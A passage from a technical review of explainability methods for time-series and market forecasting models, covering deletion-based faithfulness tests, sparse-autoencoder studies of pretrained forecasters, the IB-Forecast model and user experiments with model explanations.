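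Neither test is always right. A network might recognize a level shift from its edges alone. An explanation that highlights only the edges would then be faithful but miss most of the 60 planted steps. In describing *xaitimesynth*, a software package for creating such tests, Baer (2026) warns that a network may also use a shortcut that the researcher planted by accident, such as a difference in overall variability between the classes. A planted answer shows where the signal is in the data, but the network may have used something else. Deletion tests the network itself, but its results depend on the values that replace the deleted inputs.

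### Sales forecasts and exchange rates

Two forecasting studies from 2026 use deletion tests on real data. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) explains a network that predicts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90 days. The method starts from a neutral input, reveals groups of real inputs one at a time, such as the recent trend and promotions, and records each change in the forecast as that group's contribution. The contributions add up exactly to the forecast, but they depend on the order in which the groups are revealed, because the method doesn't average over different orders as Shapley values do.

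To test faithfulness, Kechyn ranked the inputs of 30 randomly chosen series by importance and masked them in that order. The forecast changed faster than when inputs were masked in random order, with an average gap of 0.217. Revealing the inputs in order of importance also recovered the forecast faster than revealing them in random order, with an average gap of 0.271. Both results are statistically significant.

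The gaps varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If the gaps are normally distributed, the ranking did worse than random order for nearly one in five series in the masking test and more than one in four in the revealing test. Kechyn acknowledges that the result supports the method on average but not for every series. The tested ranking seems to come from a version of SHAP, since it depended on a random background sample. If so, the test doesn't validate the step-by-step contributions that a store manager would read.

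*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) explains MOMENT, a pretrained forecaster, meaning one that has learned from a large collection of series and can predict new ones with little or no further training. NVExplain shifts the look-back window forward one step at a time, measures how far the network's internal state moves at each step, and uses these distances to score the past 128 time steps. A fuller version also fits a simple linear model that imitates the forecaster near the current input.

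The table shows the percentage of forecast steps that passed a deletion test. A step passed if replacing the top-ranked past values with the data set's average moved the forecast noticeably, and clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked values did.

| Method | Exchange rates | Transformer temperature | Flu cases | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.3 | 13.9 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Attention | 13.3 | 21.8 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
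| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| TimeSHAP | 67.6 | 99.1 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| NVExplain, distances only | 88.9 | 99.1 | 67.1 | 96.3 |
| NVExplain, fuller version | 59.9 | 96.8 | 50.6 | 72.1 |

On exchange rates, the fuller version fell from 88.9% to 59.9%. Li and colleagues say this is because the linear imitation can't follow a strongly nonlinear forecaster. Rudin sees this weakness in all such imitations. Exchange rates on neighbouring days are also nearly identical, so the linear imitation may pick one day from a group almost arbitrarily.

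The high score of the simpler version is less impressive than it looks. Its published formula is:

score of lag j = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mⱼwⱼ

Here m₁ is the distance the internal state moved at the latest step, m₂ the distance at the step before, and so on. The weights w are positive and shrink with age. Since no term can be negative, the score grows with j whatever the network does, so the formula as written always ranks the oldest values highest. But the published plot shows the recent values on top, so the software may count in the opposite direction. Unless the software also differs from the formula in some other way, the ranking is still the same for every forecast, and a rule that always selected the latest days without examining the network would pass just as often.

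The replacement value also makes the test easier to pass on exchange rates. These rates can drift far from their long-run average, so replacing the latest ones with that average can look like a sudden jump, which would change most forecasts.

### Inside a pretrained forecaster

Input attributions can't show what a network calculates from the days it uses. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) looks for those calculations inside Chronos-T5-Large, a pretrained forecaster with 710 million parameters. Chronos assigns each value of a series to one of 4,096 bins and processes the bins much as a language model processes words. A 24-layer encoder reads the past values, and a 24-layer decoder produces the forecast.

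At each time step, a layer outputs 1,024 numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it may help to represent several patterns. Mishra therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the 1,024 numbers as a combination of 8,192 "features" and then reconstructs the original numbers from them. Only 64 features can be active at a time, which encourages each one to represent a single pattern, such as a sudden rise in level. Mishra tried to name the features by checking which ones responded to artificial series with known trends, cycles and jumps, but only 17% received a name.

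Mishra then set one feature at a time to zero, put the reconstructed numbers back into Chronos and measured the change in forecast error. All 392 ablations increased the error. Mishra also removed larger and larger groups of features. The last column shows the error at the start and end of this process.

| Encoder layer | Features tested | Average increase | Largest increase | Error as the group grows |
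|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 64 | 3.05 | 26.32 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| Middle | 64 | 5.15 | 38.61 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| Last | 64 | 3.73 | 11.65 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| Last, larger test | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 → 3.58 |

The middle layer had many features for sudden changes in level and few for seasonal cycles, so Mishra concludes that Chronos depends more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognizing regular patterns. The last encoder layer had the most named features, yet removing 64 of them at once improved the forecasts. Mishra suggests that these features improve forecasts for other kinds of data but worsen them for the test data, which are temperatures of electricity transformers.

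Reconstruction error is a simpler explanation for part of this. Mishra compared each ablated forecast with the original one, but the ablated forecasts also contain the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. If the original error is 1.2 and an imperfect reconstruction alone raises it to 3.6, removing a useless feature would seem to increase the error by 2.4. This would explain why 200 different features had nearly the same effect, and why removing all 200 together changed almost nothing. It can't explain the largest effects in the middle layer, where some features probably do matter. Comparing the ablated forecasts with forecasts from the full reconstruction would separate the effect of removing a feature from the reconstruction error.

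Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, found much weaker effects in a small transformer trained separately on each of eight data sets, including exchange rates. Multiplying the activity of each of the ten most active features by five changed the exchange-rate forecasts by only 0.01 to 0.04 standard deviations of the data. The features helped to reconstruct the network's internal numbers but had little influence on its forecasts.

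In principle, internal features could help someone who has to judge a single forecast. An analyst could check whether a "sudden fall" feature was active today, turn it off and see how the forecast changes, without feeding the network an impossible price. But the altered internal state might be one the network never produces. The analyst would also need a reliable name for the feature, and 83% of the features in Chronos have none. Neither study explains individual forecasts in this way.

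### Features in stock-market models

*When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to a network that represents stock charts for predicting returns. To find a feature for a known chart pattern, the researchers collected 50 real charts that show it, looked for features that were active on all of them, and chose the one for which the examples that activated it most strongly best matched the pattern. With so many candidates, a convincing match isn't surprising, and it doesn't show that the return forecast depends on the feature.

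Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) show in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* how badly such an analysis can mislead. They used daily data for 50 large US companies from 2004 to 2025 to train a Mamba network, which processes a series step by step and learns how much of each new input to store. In an earlier version of the study, the network's internal features identified rising, falling and sideways markets perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 1.00.

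That result came from the experiment's design. Three of the network's inputs also helped define the market labels, and part of its training taught it to predict those labels. Roy and colleagues removed both sources of help, chose the companies without hindsight and used labels that didn't overlap with the inputs.

| Source of the market classification | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Internal features, original design | 1.00 |
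| Internal features, with controls | 0.398 |
| Simple classifier on the raw inputs | 0.435 |
| Internal features of an untrained network | 0.364 |

With the controls, the trained network's features were no better than the raw inputs and hardly better than those of a network with random weights. Neither source of help raised the score much above 0.40 by itself, so checking for only one could have missed the problem. A few features still tracked measures of financial stress that the network hadn't received as inputs. Roy and colleagues call this result modest. The correlation also doesn't show that the features affect the network's forecasts.

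## A direct test of built-in against post-hoc explanations

Most tests of faithfulness cover either built-in explanations or post-hoc ones, so they can't show which kind does better. Zheng and colleagues scored both kinds on the same data and scale. They ran the test to introduce their own model, IB-Forecast, which selects a small part of its input and calculates the forecast from that part. IB stands for information bottleneck, the principle of keeping only the information that a prediction needs. The data come from electricity equipment and a weather station, so the results don't apply directly to markets.

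### How IB-Forecast calculates a forecast

IB-Forecast reads the last 96 values of several series and predicts the next 96 to 720 values of each.

It first removes what it treats as background. From each series it subtracts the window's average, μ, and divides by the window's standard deviation, σ. It then subtracts a seasonal profile, Q, which is a learned table of the typical value at each point in a cycle, such as each hour of the day:

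deviation = (value − μ) ÷ σ − Q

Suppose electricity demand averaged 50 units over the window with a standard deviation of 10, and demand at 6 p.m. is usually one standard deviation above average. A reading of 65 at 6 p.m. is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so its deviation from the usual 6 p.m. level is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5.

The model then cuts each series of deviations into 8 patches of 12 consecutive values, so the seven series give 56 patches. A small transformer, the gate network, assigns each patch a probability. Patches with a probability above 0.5 are open, and the model sets the deviations in all the others to zero. Closing a patch therefore means assuming that the series followed its usual pattern. If the 6 p.m. reading were in a closed patch, the last stage would treat demand as 60 instead of 65.

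That last stage, the readout, is a network that predicts each series' future deviations from its own open patches. The model then restores the background:

forecast = μ + σ × (predicted deviation + Q)

If the predicted deviation for 6 p.m. tomorrow is 0.3, the forecast is 50 + 10 × (0.3 + 1.0) = 63.

The explanation consists of the open patches and the background values. It requires no extra computation, whereas occlusion needs 56 more runs of the model to test every patch of seven series. But it shows only which stretches of data the readout used, not whether each one raised or lowered the forecast.

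Training minimizes a loss with four terms:

loss = squared forecast error + β × (distance of the gate probabilities from a preset value) + λ × (average gate probability − ρ)² + penalty for scattered selections

The user chooses the budget ρ. With ρ = 0.2, the third term pushes the model to open about a fifth of the patches. The models in the faithfulness test opened 13.9% of them on the first data set, 16.8% on the second and 20.4% on the third.

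### The scores

Zheng and colleagues measured comprehensiveness minus sufficiency on 1,024 test windows per data set. For each window, every explanation included the same number of inputs as IB-Forecast had selected. ETTh1 and ETTm1 contain load and temperature readings from an electricity transformer, taken hourly in ETTh1 and every 15 minutes in ETTm1. Weather contains readings of 21 variables from a station in Germany.

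| Explanation | Model explained | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open patches | IB-Forecast | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Occlusion | IB-Forecast | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| TIMING | IB-Forecast | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.771 |
| Integrated gradients | IB-Forecast | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
| Dynamask | IB-Forecast | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
| Random selection | IB-Forecast | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |
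| Linear weights | DLinear | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| Patch contributions | PatchDecomp | −0.211 | −0.165 | 0.408 |
| Attention × variable weights | TFT | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

IB-Forecast's own explanation had the highest score on all three data sets. Its lead over the best post-hoc method was 0.13 on ETTh1, 0.29 on ETTm1 and 0.08 on Weather. On Weather, TIMING, a version of integrated gradients for time series, did better than occlusion. Dynamask, which searches for a small set of inputs that preserves the forecast, did poorly even after 500 steps of optimization. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a search after training can't recover the selective calculation that training built into the model.

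The TFT scored very low on ETTh1, where keeping only its top-ranked inputs moved the forecast 2.28 times as far as masking every input did. This can happen when inputs push a forecast in opposite directions, because their effects cancel out when all of them are masked. The result adds to the evidence that attention and variable weights are a poor guide to what a forecast depends on, although this version of the TFT lacked the original's calendar inputs.

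### Exact explanations with low scores

DLinear is a linear model that splits a series into a moving average and a remainder and forecasts each as a weighted sum of past values, so we can calculate exactly how much each past value contributed. This explanation is always faithful, yet DLinear scored only 0.387 on ETTh1. As we saw earlier with the invented formulas, the score is higher for models whose outputs depend mostly on a few inputs.

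Other measures of faithfulness don't reward concentration. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes one called infidelity, which uses the attributions to predict how the output will respond to a change in the inputs:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Suppose a forecast is 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃. If x₁ falls by 1 and x₃ by 2, the coefficients predict a drop of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the output drops by exactly 0.9. The match is exact for any change to the inputs of a linear formula, so DLinear would have an infidelity of zero on every data set. Infidelity couldn't be applied directly to IB-Forecast's explanation, because a list of open patches contains no sizes or signs from which to predict a change.

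DLinear's scores therefore mostly measure how widely it spreads influence across the readings, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. If all contributions pushed the forecast in the same direction, a score of 0.387 would mean that the named 14% of readings supplied about 69% of the forecast's movement. On Weather, where DLinear scored only 0.01 less than IB-Forecast, the named 20% would have supplied about 92%. A user who wants a short list of influential readings has good reason to prefer a model that concentrates its influence, but a low score doesn't mean that DLinear's explanation is wrong.

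The network in *PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) also produces forecasts that split exactly into contributions, one per patch. The split is possible because the network encodes each patch separately, combines the patches in a single attention layer and uses only linear steps after that. However, each patch's attention weight depends on all the other patches, so deleting one changes the contributions of the rest. The split is exact for the forecast the model made, but it doesn't show what the model would forecast without a given patch.

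In their own test on electricity prices in five markets, Tomioka and Yoshimura removed the 5% to 15% of inputs with the largest contributions. PatchDecomp's forecasts changed more than when they removed random patches, and more than the TFT's did when they removed its top inputs. This seems to conflict with PatchDecomp's negative scores, but the tests differ. Tomioka and Yoshimura measured only comprehensiveness, and they replaced deleted values with the average of the test data instead of the window's average. Their forecasts also depended mainly on a few patches, which held the latest day's prices and the published predictions of load and generation for the next day.

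PatchDecomp's ranking probably contains real information despite the negative scores. If a model spread its influence evenly, a random 13.9% of its inputs would score about −0.72, well below PatchDecomp's −0.211 on ETTh1. Scoring random selections on PatchDecomp itself would settle the question, but Zheng and colleagues report random selections only for IB-Forecast.

### Accuracy and ablations

IB-Forecast had a mean squared error of 0.344 averaged over five data sets and four horizons, compared with 0.343 for TQNet, the best black box. On the same average, PatchDecomp had 0.358, DLinear 0.407 and the TFT 0.420. On the road traffic data, which has 862 series, IB-Forecast's error was 9% higher than TQNet's. The comparison doesn't include a naive forecast.

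The accuracy results probably come from less restricted models than the faithfulness results, because Zheng and colleagues mention the budget of 0.2 only for their studies of explanations. Compared with using all of the input, limiting the model to between 13% and 20% of it raised error only modestly, by at most 3.5% for squared error and up to about 6% for average absolute error.

They also removed parts of the model and retrained it on ETTh1.

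| Version | Squared error | Patches open | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.388 | 13.6% | 0.959 |
| Readout bypasses the gates | 0.382 | 0% | −1.000 |
| Gates can be partly open | 0.378 | 9.9% | 0.62 |
| No seasonal profile | 0.428 | 24.2% | 0.999 |
| No budget | 0.380 | 100% | 1.000 |

Bypassing or softening the gates made the forecasts slightly more accurate but ruined the explanation, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the damage. Without a budget, the model opened every patch and got a perfect but meaningless score. The version without a seasonal profile had by far the largest error, yet it got a nearly perfect score while opening only a quarter of the patches, which illustrates that the score does not measure accuracy.

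### Planted drivers and a decoy

To check the explanations without deleting anything, Zheng and colleagues created four artificial series with a daily cycle and irrelevant background waves. In about half the cases they also planted a driver, either a six-step pulse or a 24-step trend, that affected the series' later values. In a third version, they added a decoy, a weaker and noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the same series.

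The table shows the chance that an explanation ranks a planted reading above another reading; random guessing would score 0.5. Occlusion and integrated gradients are again used to explain IB-Forecast.

| Explanation | Pulse | Pulse with decoy | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| PatchDecomp | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |
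| TFT | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.515 |

IB-Forecast ranked first each time, but it tended to select extra readings around each event. Its precision score for pulses was 0.471, compared with 0.711 for occlusion and 0.755 for PatchDecomp. PatchDecomp also forecast the pulse data with about half the squared error, 0.16 against 0.30.

The decoy result depends heavily on β, the weight on the second term of the loss. IB-Forecast scored between 0.85 and 0.88 with β = 0.1, but between 0.09 and 0.36 with β = 0.02, far worse than guessing, because it selected the decoy. The models for ETTh1, ETTm1 and Weather all used β = 0.02. Their selections may not have the same fault, since other settings, including the patch length, differed from those in the decoy test, but real data have no planted answer that would reveal it.

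Selecting a decoy is still faithful if the readout uses it. Zheng and colleagues attribute PatchDecomp's lower score in this version to its forecaster using the decoy. If they are right, PatchDecomp's explanation described the model correctly and scored lower as a result.

### The conditions of the test

The test replaced deleted values with the model's estimate of a normal value, μ + σ × Q, which IB-Forecast also assumes for every closed patch. If the same patches stayed open throughout the test, IB-Forecast would score exactly 1 by construction, because deleting the open patches would leave the readout with only zeros, as masking everything does, and deleting the closed ones would change nothing.

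Zheng and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that it keeps the altered inputs realistic, while a raw value of zero could be absurd. They also gave Dynamask the same replacement values, and for models without a seasonal profile they replaced deleted values with the window's average. These are reasonable answers, and any replacement favors some model. Scoring the models again with a different replacement, such as readings from the same hour on another day, would show how much of the lead depends on the original choice.

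Scores of this kind can also be easy to raise. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) added a detector to a film-review classifier that recognized texts with missing words and adjusted the classifier's confidence to improve the score. The comprehensiveness of attention explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65. The predictions and explanations for complete reviews didn't change. IB-Forecast contains no such trick, but its developers built the model and the test around the same definition of a missing input, so a high score is less surprising.

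The choice of model also matters. Zheng and colleagues used all the post-hoc methods to explain IB-Forecast, whose gates are either open or closed. Gradients can't pass through such gates, so the team ran the gradient methods and Dynamask on a softened version whose gates could be partly open. These methods therefore explained a slightly different model from the one that made the forecasts. Occlusion ran on the real model, which may be part of why it did best on two of the three data sets. In TIMING's favor, the team tried several settings of it for each data set and reported the best.

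The table doesn't show how well occlusion would explain a black box that a bank already has. Occlusion might do worse on an ordinary network, which may draw on the whole window, so that no short list of inputs could score well. Integrated gradients might do better on a network without hard gates. Applying the post-hoc methods to TQNet would have been the natural comparison, since it was the most accurate black box in the study.

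### Information in the choice of patches

The readout doesn't receive the values in closed patches, but the gate network uses the entire window to select which patches to close. A closed patch can therefore affect the forecast by changing which other patches are open. There are about 1.4 billion ways to choose eight open patches out of 56, so the selection itself can carry a lot of information.

Suppose a market version forecasts a share index and also takes the VIX as an input. The readout forecasts each series only from that series' own patches, so it can't use VIX values directly to forecast the index. But the gate network could open Monday's index patch when the VIX is high and Friday's when it is low, and the readout could learn to forecast a fall whenever Monday's patch is open. The user would then see Monday's index values presented as the basis for the forecast, even though the VIX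 had determined it.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) first showed that models can hide predictions in their selections in this way when one network chooses inputs and another learns to predict from them. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) call an explanation "encoding" if the fact that the model selected those inputs still helps to predict the outcome once we know their values. In their simplest example, an explanation for a pneumonia diagnosis names the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair color when it isn't. Neither value has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knows which one the explanation named can make the diagnosis. Puli and colleagues prove that several established tests can give such an explanation a top score.

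This can happen without any intent to deceive. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather, so temperature always matters as the switch between them. A model that must keep its list of inputs short can leave temperature out on every warm day by setting it to zero, and the predicting network learns that zero means warm. In the paper's experiments with this kind of switch, an earlier method, INVASE, marked the switch as important only about 51% of the time.

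The same problem can arise in IB-Forecast because its gate and readout train together, closed patches always take the same value, and the budget discourages opening more patches. Zheng and colleagues define the explanation as which patches are selected and what values they hold. This definition is correct, since the forecast depends on nothing else given the background, but it doesn't help a user who assumes that the closed patches played no part.

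Their own results suggest that closed patches had some influence. If only the open patches mattered, replacing every closed patch with normal values would leave the forecast unchanged and give a sufficiency of 0. The measured sufficiency was 0.069 on ETTh1, 0.133 on ETTm1 and 0.077 on Weather, probably because the gate network made a different selection after the replacement. The effect is small compared with that of the open patches, but these values are averages, and it could be much larger in particular windows. A developer could measure it directly by changing only the closed patches and recording how often the selection and the forecast change.

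There are at least two ways to prevent the problem. Ellinson and colleagues fill unselected inputs with random values drawn from the data, so the predicting network can't easily detect which inputs are missing. With this change, their model typically identified the switch in every case. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) proposes choosing inputs in steps, basing each choice only on values revealed in earlier steps. Such a gate might open the latest VIX patch first and then select which index patches to read. The explanation would then include the VIX patch, because the gate had to open it to use it.

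### What carries over to markets

Daily share prices have no stable cycle, so a seasonal profile would be nearly flat. Removing the profile on ETTh1 raised the error by 10% but didn't lower the faithfulness score, so gates could still produce high faithfulness scores on market data, though the forecasts might not be competitive. A seasonal profile is better suited to trading volume within the day, which is usually heaviest near the open and the close.

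The level μ and scale σ are a bigger problem. Both depend on the whole window, including the closed patches, and the deletion test holds them fixed. A crash in a closed patch would lower μ and raise σ, changing the forecast even though no selected patch contains the crash. This may matter little for electricity data, but in volatility forecasting μ is the average volatility over the window, which supplies much of any good forecast. The explanation would then leave the main reason for the forecast in the background and highlight only the remainder.

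Prices have a different problem. Suppose a share has averaged 100 over the window and now trades at 110. With a flat profile and every patch closed, the model would forecast about 100, while the naive forecast is 110. The gate would have to open the latest patch just to pass today's price to the readout, so it would highlight recent days in nearly every window.

The budget also pushes the model to open about 20% of patches whether or not any of them help predict returns. The penalty is the same for opening 5% as for opening 35%, because both are 15 points from the target. If returns were pure noise, a user would still see highlighted periods that predict nothing, possibly with a high faithfulness score.

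No published study seems to have compared built-in and post-hoc explanations on one scale using shares, bonds, exchange rates or market volatility. Tomioka and Yoshimura used electricity prices, which are market prices but have strong daily cycles, and both models in their test have built-in explanations. Li and colleagues used exchange rates, but applied every method to the same pretrained network. Deleting the past values with the least attention changed the forecasts more than deleting those with the most, but the network wasn't designed to offer its attention weights as an explanation. *TimeLitmus* (2026) includes financial series, but it tests whether language models' predictions follow the reasons they give. The models cited the relevant event almost every time, but their predictions reflected it much less consistently.

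A proper financial comparison would need at least one readable model, such as HAR for volatility, and a black box of similar accuracy that beats the naive forecast. Researchers would score each explanation against random and best-possible lists for its own model, so as not to penalize models that draw on many inputs. They would also need to repeat the test in calm and turbulent periods, since a gate trained mostly on quiet markets may select poorly in a crisis.

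## What users do with explanations and what bank supervisors ask for

Deletion scores and planted answers test explanations without involving the people who will read them. A trader could ignore a faithful explanation, misread it or become overconfident because of it. Experiments with people can detect these problems, but few use market forecasts. Most of the evidence comes from studies of house prices, fraud detection and electricity use.

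### A visible formula and its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing inside a model helps people use it. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

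In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed the predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model as a black box. Following them more closely would have improved their estimates, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate on average than the participants' own estimates.

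The last two apartments were unusual. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see that coefficient corrected the prediction less than participants who couldn't. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Participants who had worked without any model estimated its price most accurately.

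Three further experiments looked for the cause.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Visible formula made mistakes harder to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Only without the warning |

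Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. The warning and the early estimate both drew attention back to it.

A trader reading a VIX formula could make the same mistake, checking the arithmetic without noticing that today's market is unlike the training data. Both remedies would be easy to copy, since the trader could write down a forecast before seeing the model's and the software could warn when the inputs are unusual. An input's distance from the nearest Fuzzformer cluster would be a natural basis for this warning. Traders may spot errors better than these participants, since the participants were members of the public recruited online.

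The experiments are more encouraging for a validator, the specialist who checks a model before a bank uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients where the formula would fail. A readable model can therefore help someone with time to search for its weaknesses, even if it doesn't help someone who must judge one prediction after another.

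### Confidence without accuracy

Shapley values depend on what replaces a left-out input. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of replacement matters to users. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five data sets, which included credit applications and real payments. For each case, they saw a model's risk score, usually with one of eight versions of Shapley values, and decided whether the case was risky.

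The table gives odds ratios for three of the versions. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from seeing the score without an explanation. For clarity, it means no difference from the average rating.

| Replacement for a left-out input | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Values drawn separately for each input | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
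| Values likely given the other inputs | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy, but several made participants more confident. If participants were strongly confident in half of the decisions they made without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.2, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

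Explanations made by replacing inputs with zero scored best on a deletion test of faithfulness, but participants found them the most confusing. In general, deletion scores didn't predict which explanations people would find clear. A validator can still use the scores to check whether an explanation matches the model, but not to judge whether a trader will understand it.

Other research is more favourable. *Perceived System Predictability*, a 2026 paper on measuring users' perceptions, cites an experiment on stock-price prediction in which explanations helped people judge whether the model's outputs were correct, which is close to what a trader needs. However, the paper also cites comparative work in which the feeling that a system is explainable correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy. To find out whether explanations help its traders, a bank should therefore score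 their decisions with and without explanations, rather than ask traders whether they like the explanations.

### A language model describes stock forecasts

Shapley values are hard for many people to read, so some developers use a language model to turn them into prose. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, try to stop the language model from inventing things. The forecasts come from boosted trees, which predict each share's return next month from 30 characteristics such as momentum and trading volume. The trees were trained on data for 1995–2009 and tested on data for 2012–2023. The average monthly correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of shares was only 0.036.

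The system ties the text to the forecaster's attributions in four steps:

1. For each month, it averages the size of each characteristic's SHAP values over all shares and divides by the total, which gives the characteristic's share of importance.
2. It stores six months of these shares, together with the forecast and other facts, and gives every fact an identifier.
3. The language model receives the facts and writes a narrative, along with a list of claims in a fixed format. Each claim must cite an identifier.
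4. A program compares every claim with the fact it cites.

Suppose momentum's share of importance rises from 12% to 15% over six months, while volatility's falls from 14% to 13%. A claim that momentum became more important would pass if it cited the right fact, but a claim that volatility is still more important than momentum would fail. The faithfulness score is the proportion of factual claims that pass.

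Kim and colleagues varied how much of the reasoning they did for the language model in advance. These results are for Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested.

| Facts supplied | Faithfulness | Trends correct | Comparisons correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly shares of importance | 0.696 | 0.340 | 0.525 |
| + calculated changes and trends | 0.903 | 0.990 | 0.573 |
| + which characteristics overtook others | 0.996 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
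| + similar periods in the past | 0.989 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

The language model got only about a third of the trends right when it had to work them out from the raw numbers. When ordinary software did the calculations first, the model mostly had to repeat the results. This lesson is useful for anyone building such a system, although it didn't hold for every model. The faithfulness of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.656 to 0.544 as it received more facts, but fewer than half of its outputs were in a usable format.

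The program checks the list of claims but not the narrative that the user reads, so Kim and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5, read 400 narratives of each of the last two kinds. It identified the correct trend from the text in 399 of the 400 in each group, but rated the narratives only about 2 out of 5 for how well they combined the facts into an interpretation. The narratives seem to have listed facts accurately without explaining why the forecast was high or low.

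A score of 0.996 means that the claims match the stored facts, most of which come from SHAP. It doesn't measure how well the SHAP values describe the trees or how well the trees describe the market, so a validator would have to check both separately. Even a correct claim can mislead a client. The trees stayed fixed throughout the test, so momentum's share could rise only because the stocks' characteristics had changed. A client who reads that the model now relies more on momentum could easily think the model had learned something new about the market.

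Ten non-experts also rated narratives with and without the similar past periods, each of which came with a note on how the market performed afterwards. They preferred the narratives that included the periods, rating them 3.62 out of 5 on average compared with 3.16. With ten raters and two cases each, this preference may be due to chance. The periods also had almost no predictive value. When Kim and colleagues used them to predict the market's next monthly return, the average error was only about 1% lower than with periods picked at random.

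### Reassuring text about bad data

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether short written explanations of forecasts help readers make decisions. Boosted trees forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and two language models turned the SHAP values into explanations. The same two language models also played the readers, so the results are only weak evidence of how people would behave.

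The explanations didn't significantly improve readers' accuracy on any task, including estimating the size of the forecast error and predicting how a changed input would affect the forecast. In one experiment, some readers received an explanation written for a different week. Their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for readers with the right explanation and 3.81 for readers with none. These differences are small, and the right explanation had no clear advantage over the wrong one.

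The most worrying result came from a test with corrupted data. Lukassen and colleagues lowered the recorded past consumption in cold weeks, raised it in warm weeks and ran the forecaster again. The readers then had to decide whether each forecast was reliable.

| | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data (reliable) | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted data (unreliable) | 30.0% | 15.0% |

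The texts made readers more willing to call any forecast reliable, which helped slightly when the data were normal but did more harm when they were corrupted. Yet the SHAP values correctly showed how the trees had used the false readings, and the texts described those values. A trader with a faulty price feed could likewise receive a faithful, fluent explanation of a worthless forecast. Lukassen and colleagues suggest checking separately for abnormal inputs and showing any warning before the text, which is similar to the remedy that worked for the apartments.

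### Advice to pension savers

Clients who receive investment advice usually see a recommendation rather than a forecast. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 South Korean employees whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Each participant divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could then revise their choice. A bonus depended on the portfolio's simulated performance.

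Half the participants received an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half received a cautious one from GPT-4o. Both models had worked from the same product table. Half of each group also received a short paragraph explaining how the portfolio balanced return and stability.

About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the participants' final portfolios. The figure was 32% without the paragraph and 41% with it, but this gap could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a small decrease to an increase of about 22 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't rule out that explanations influence clients.

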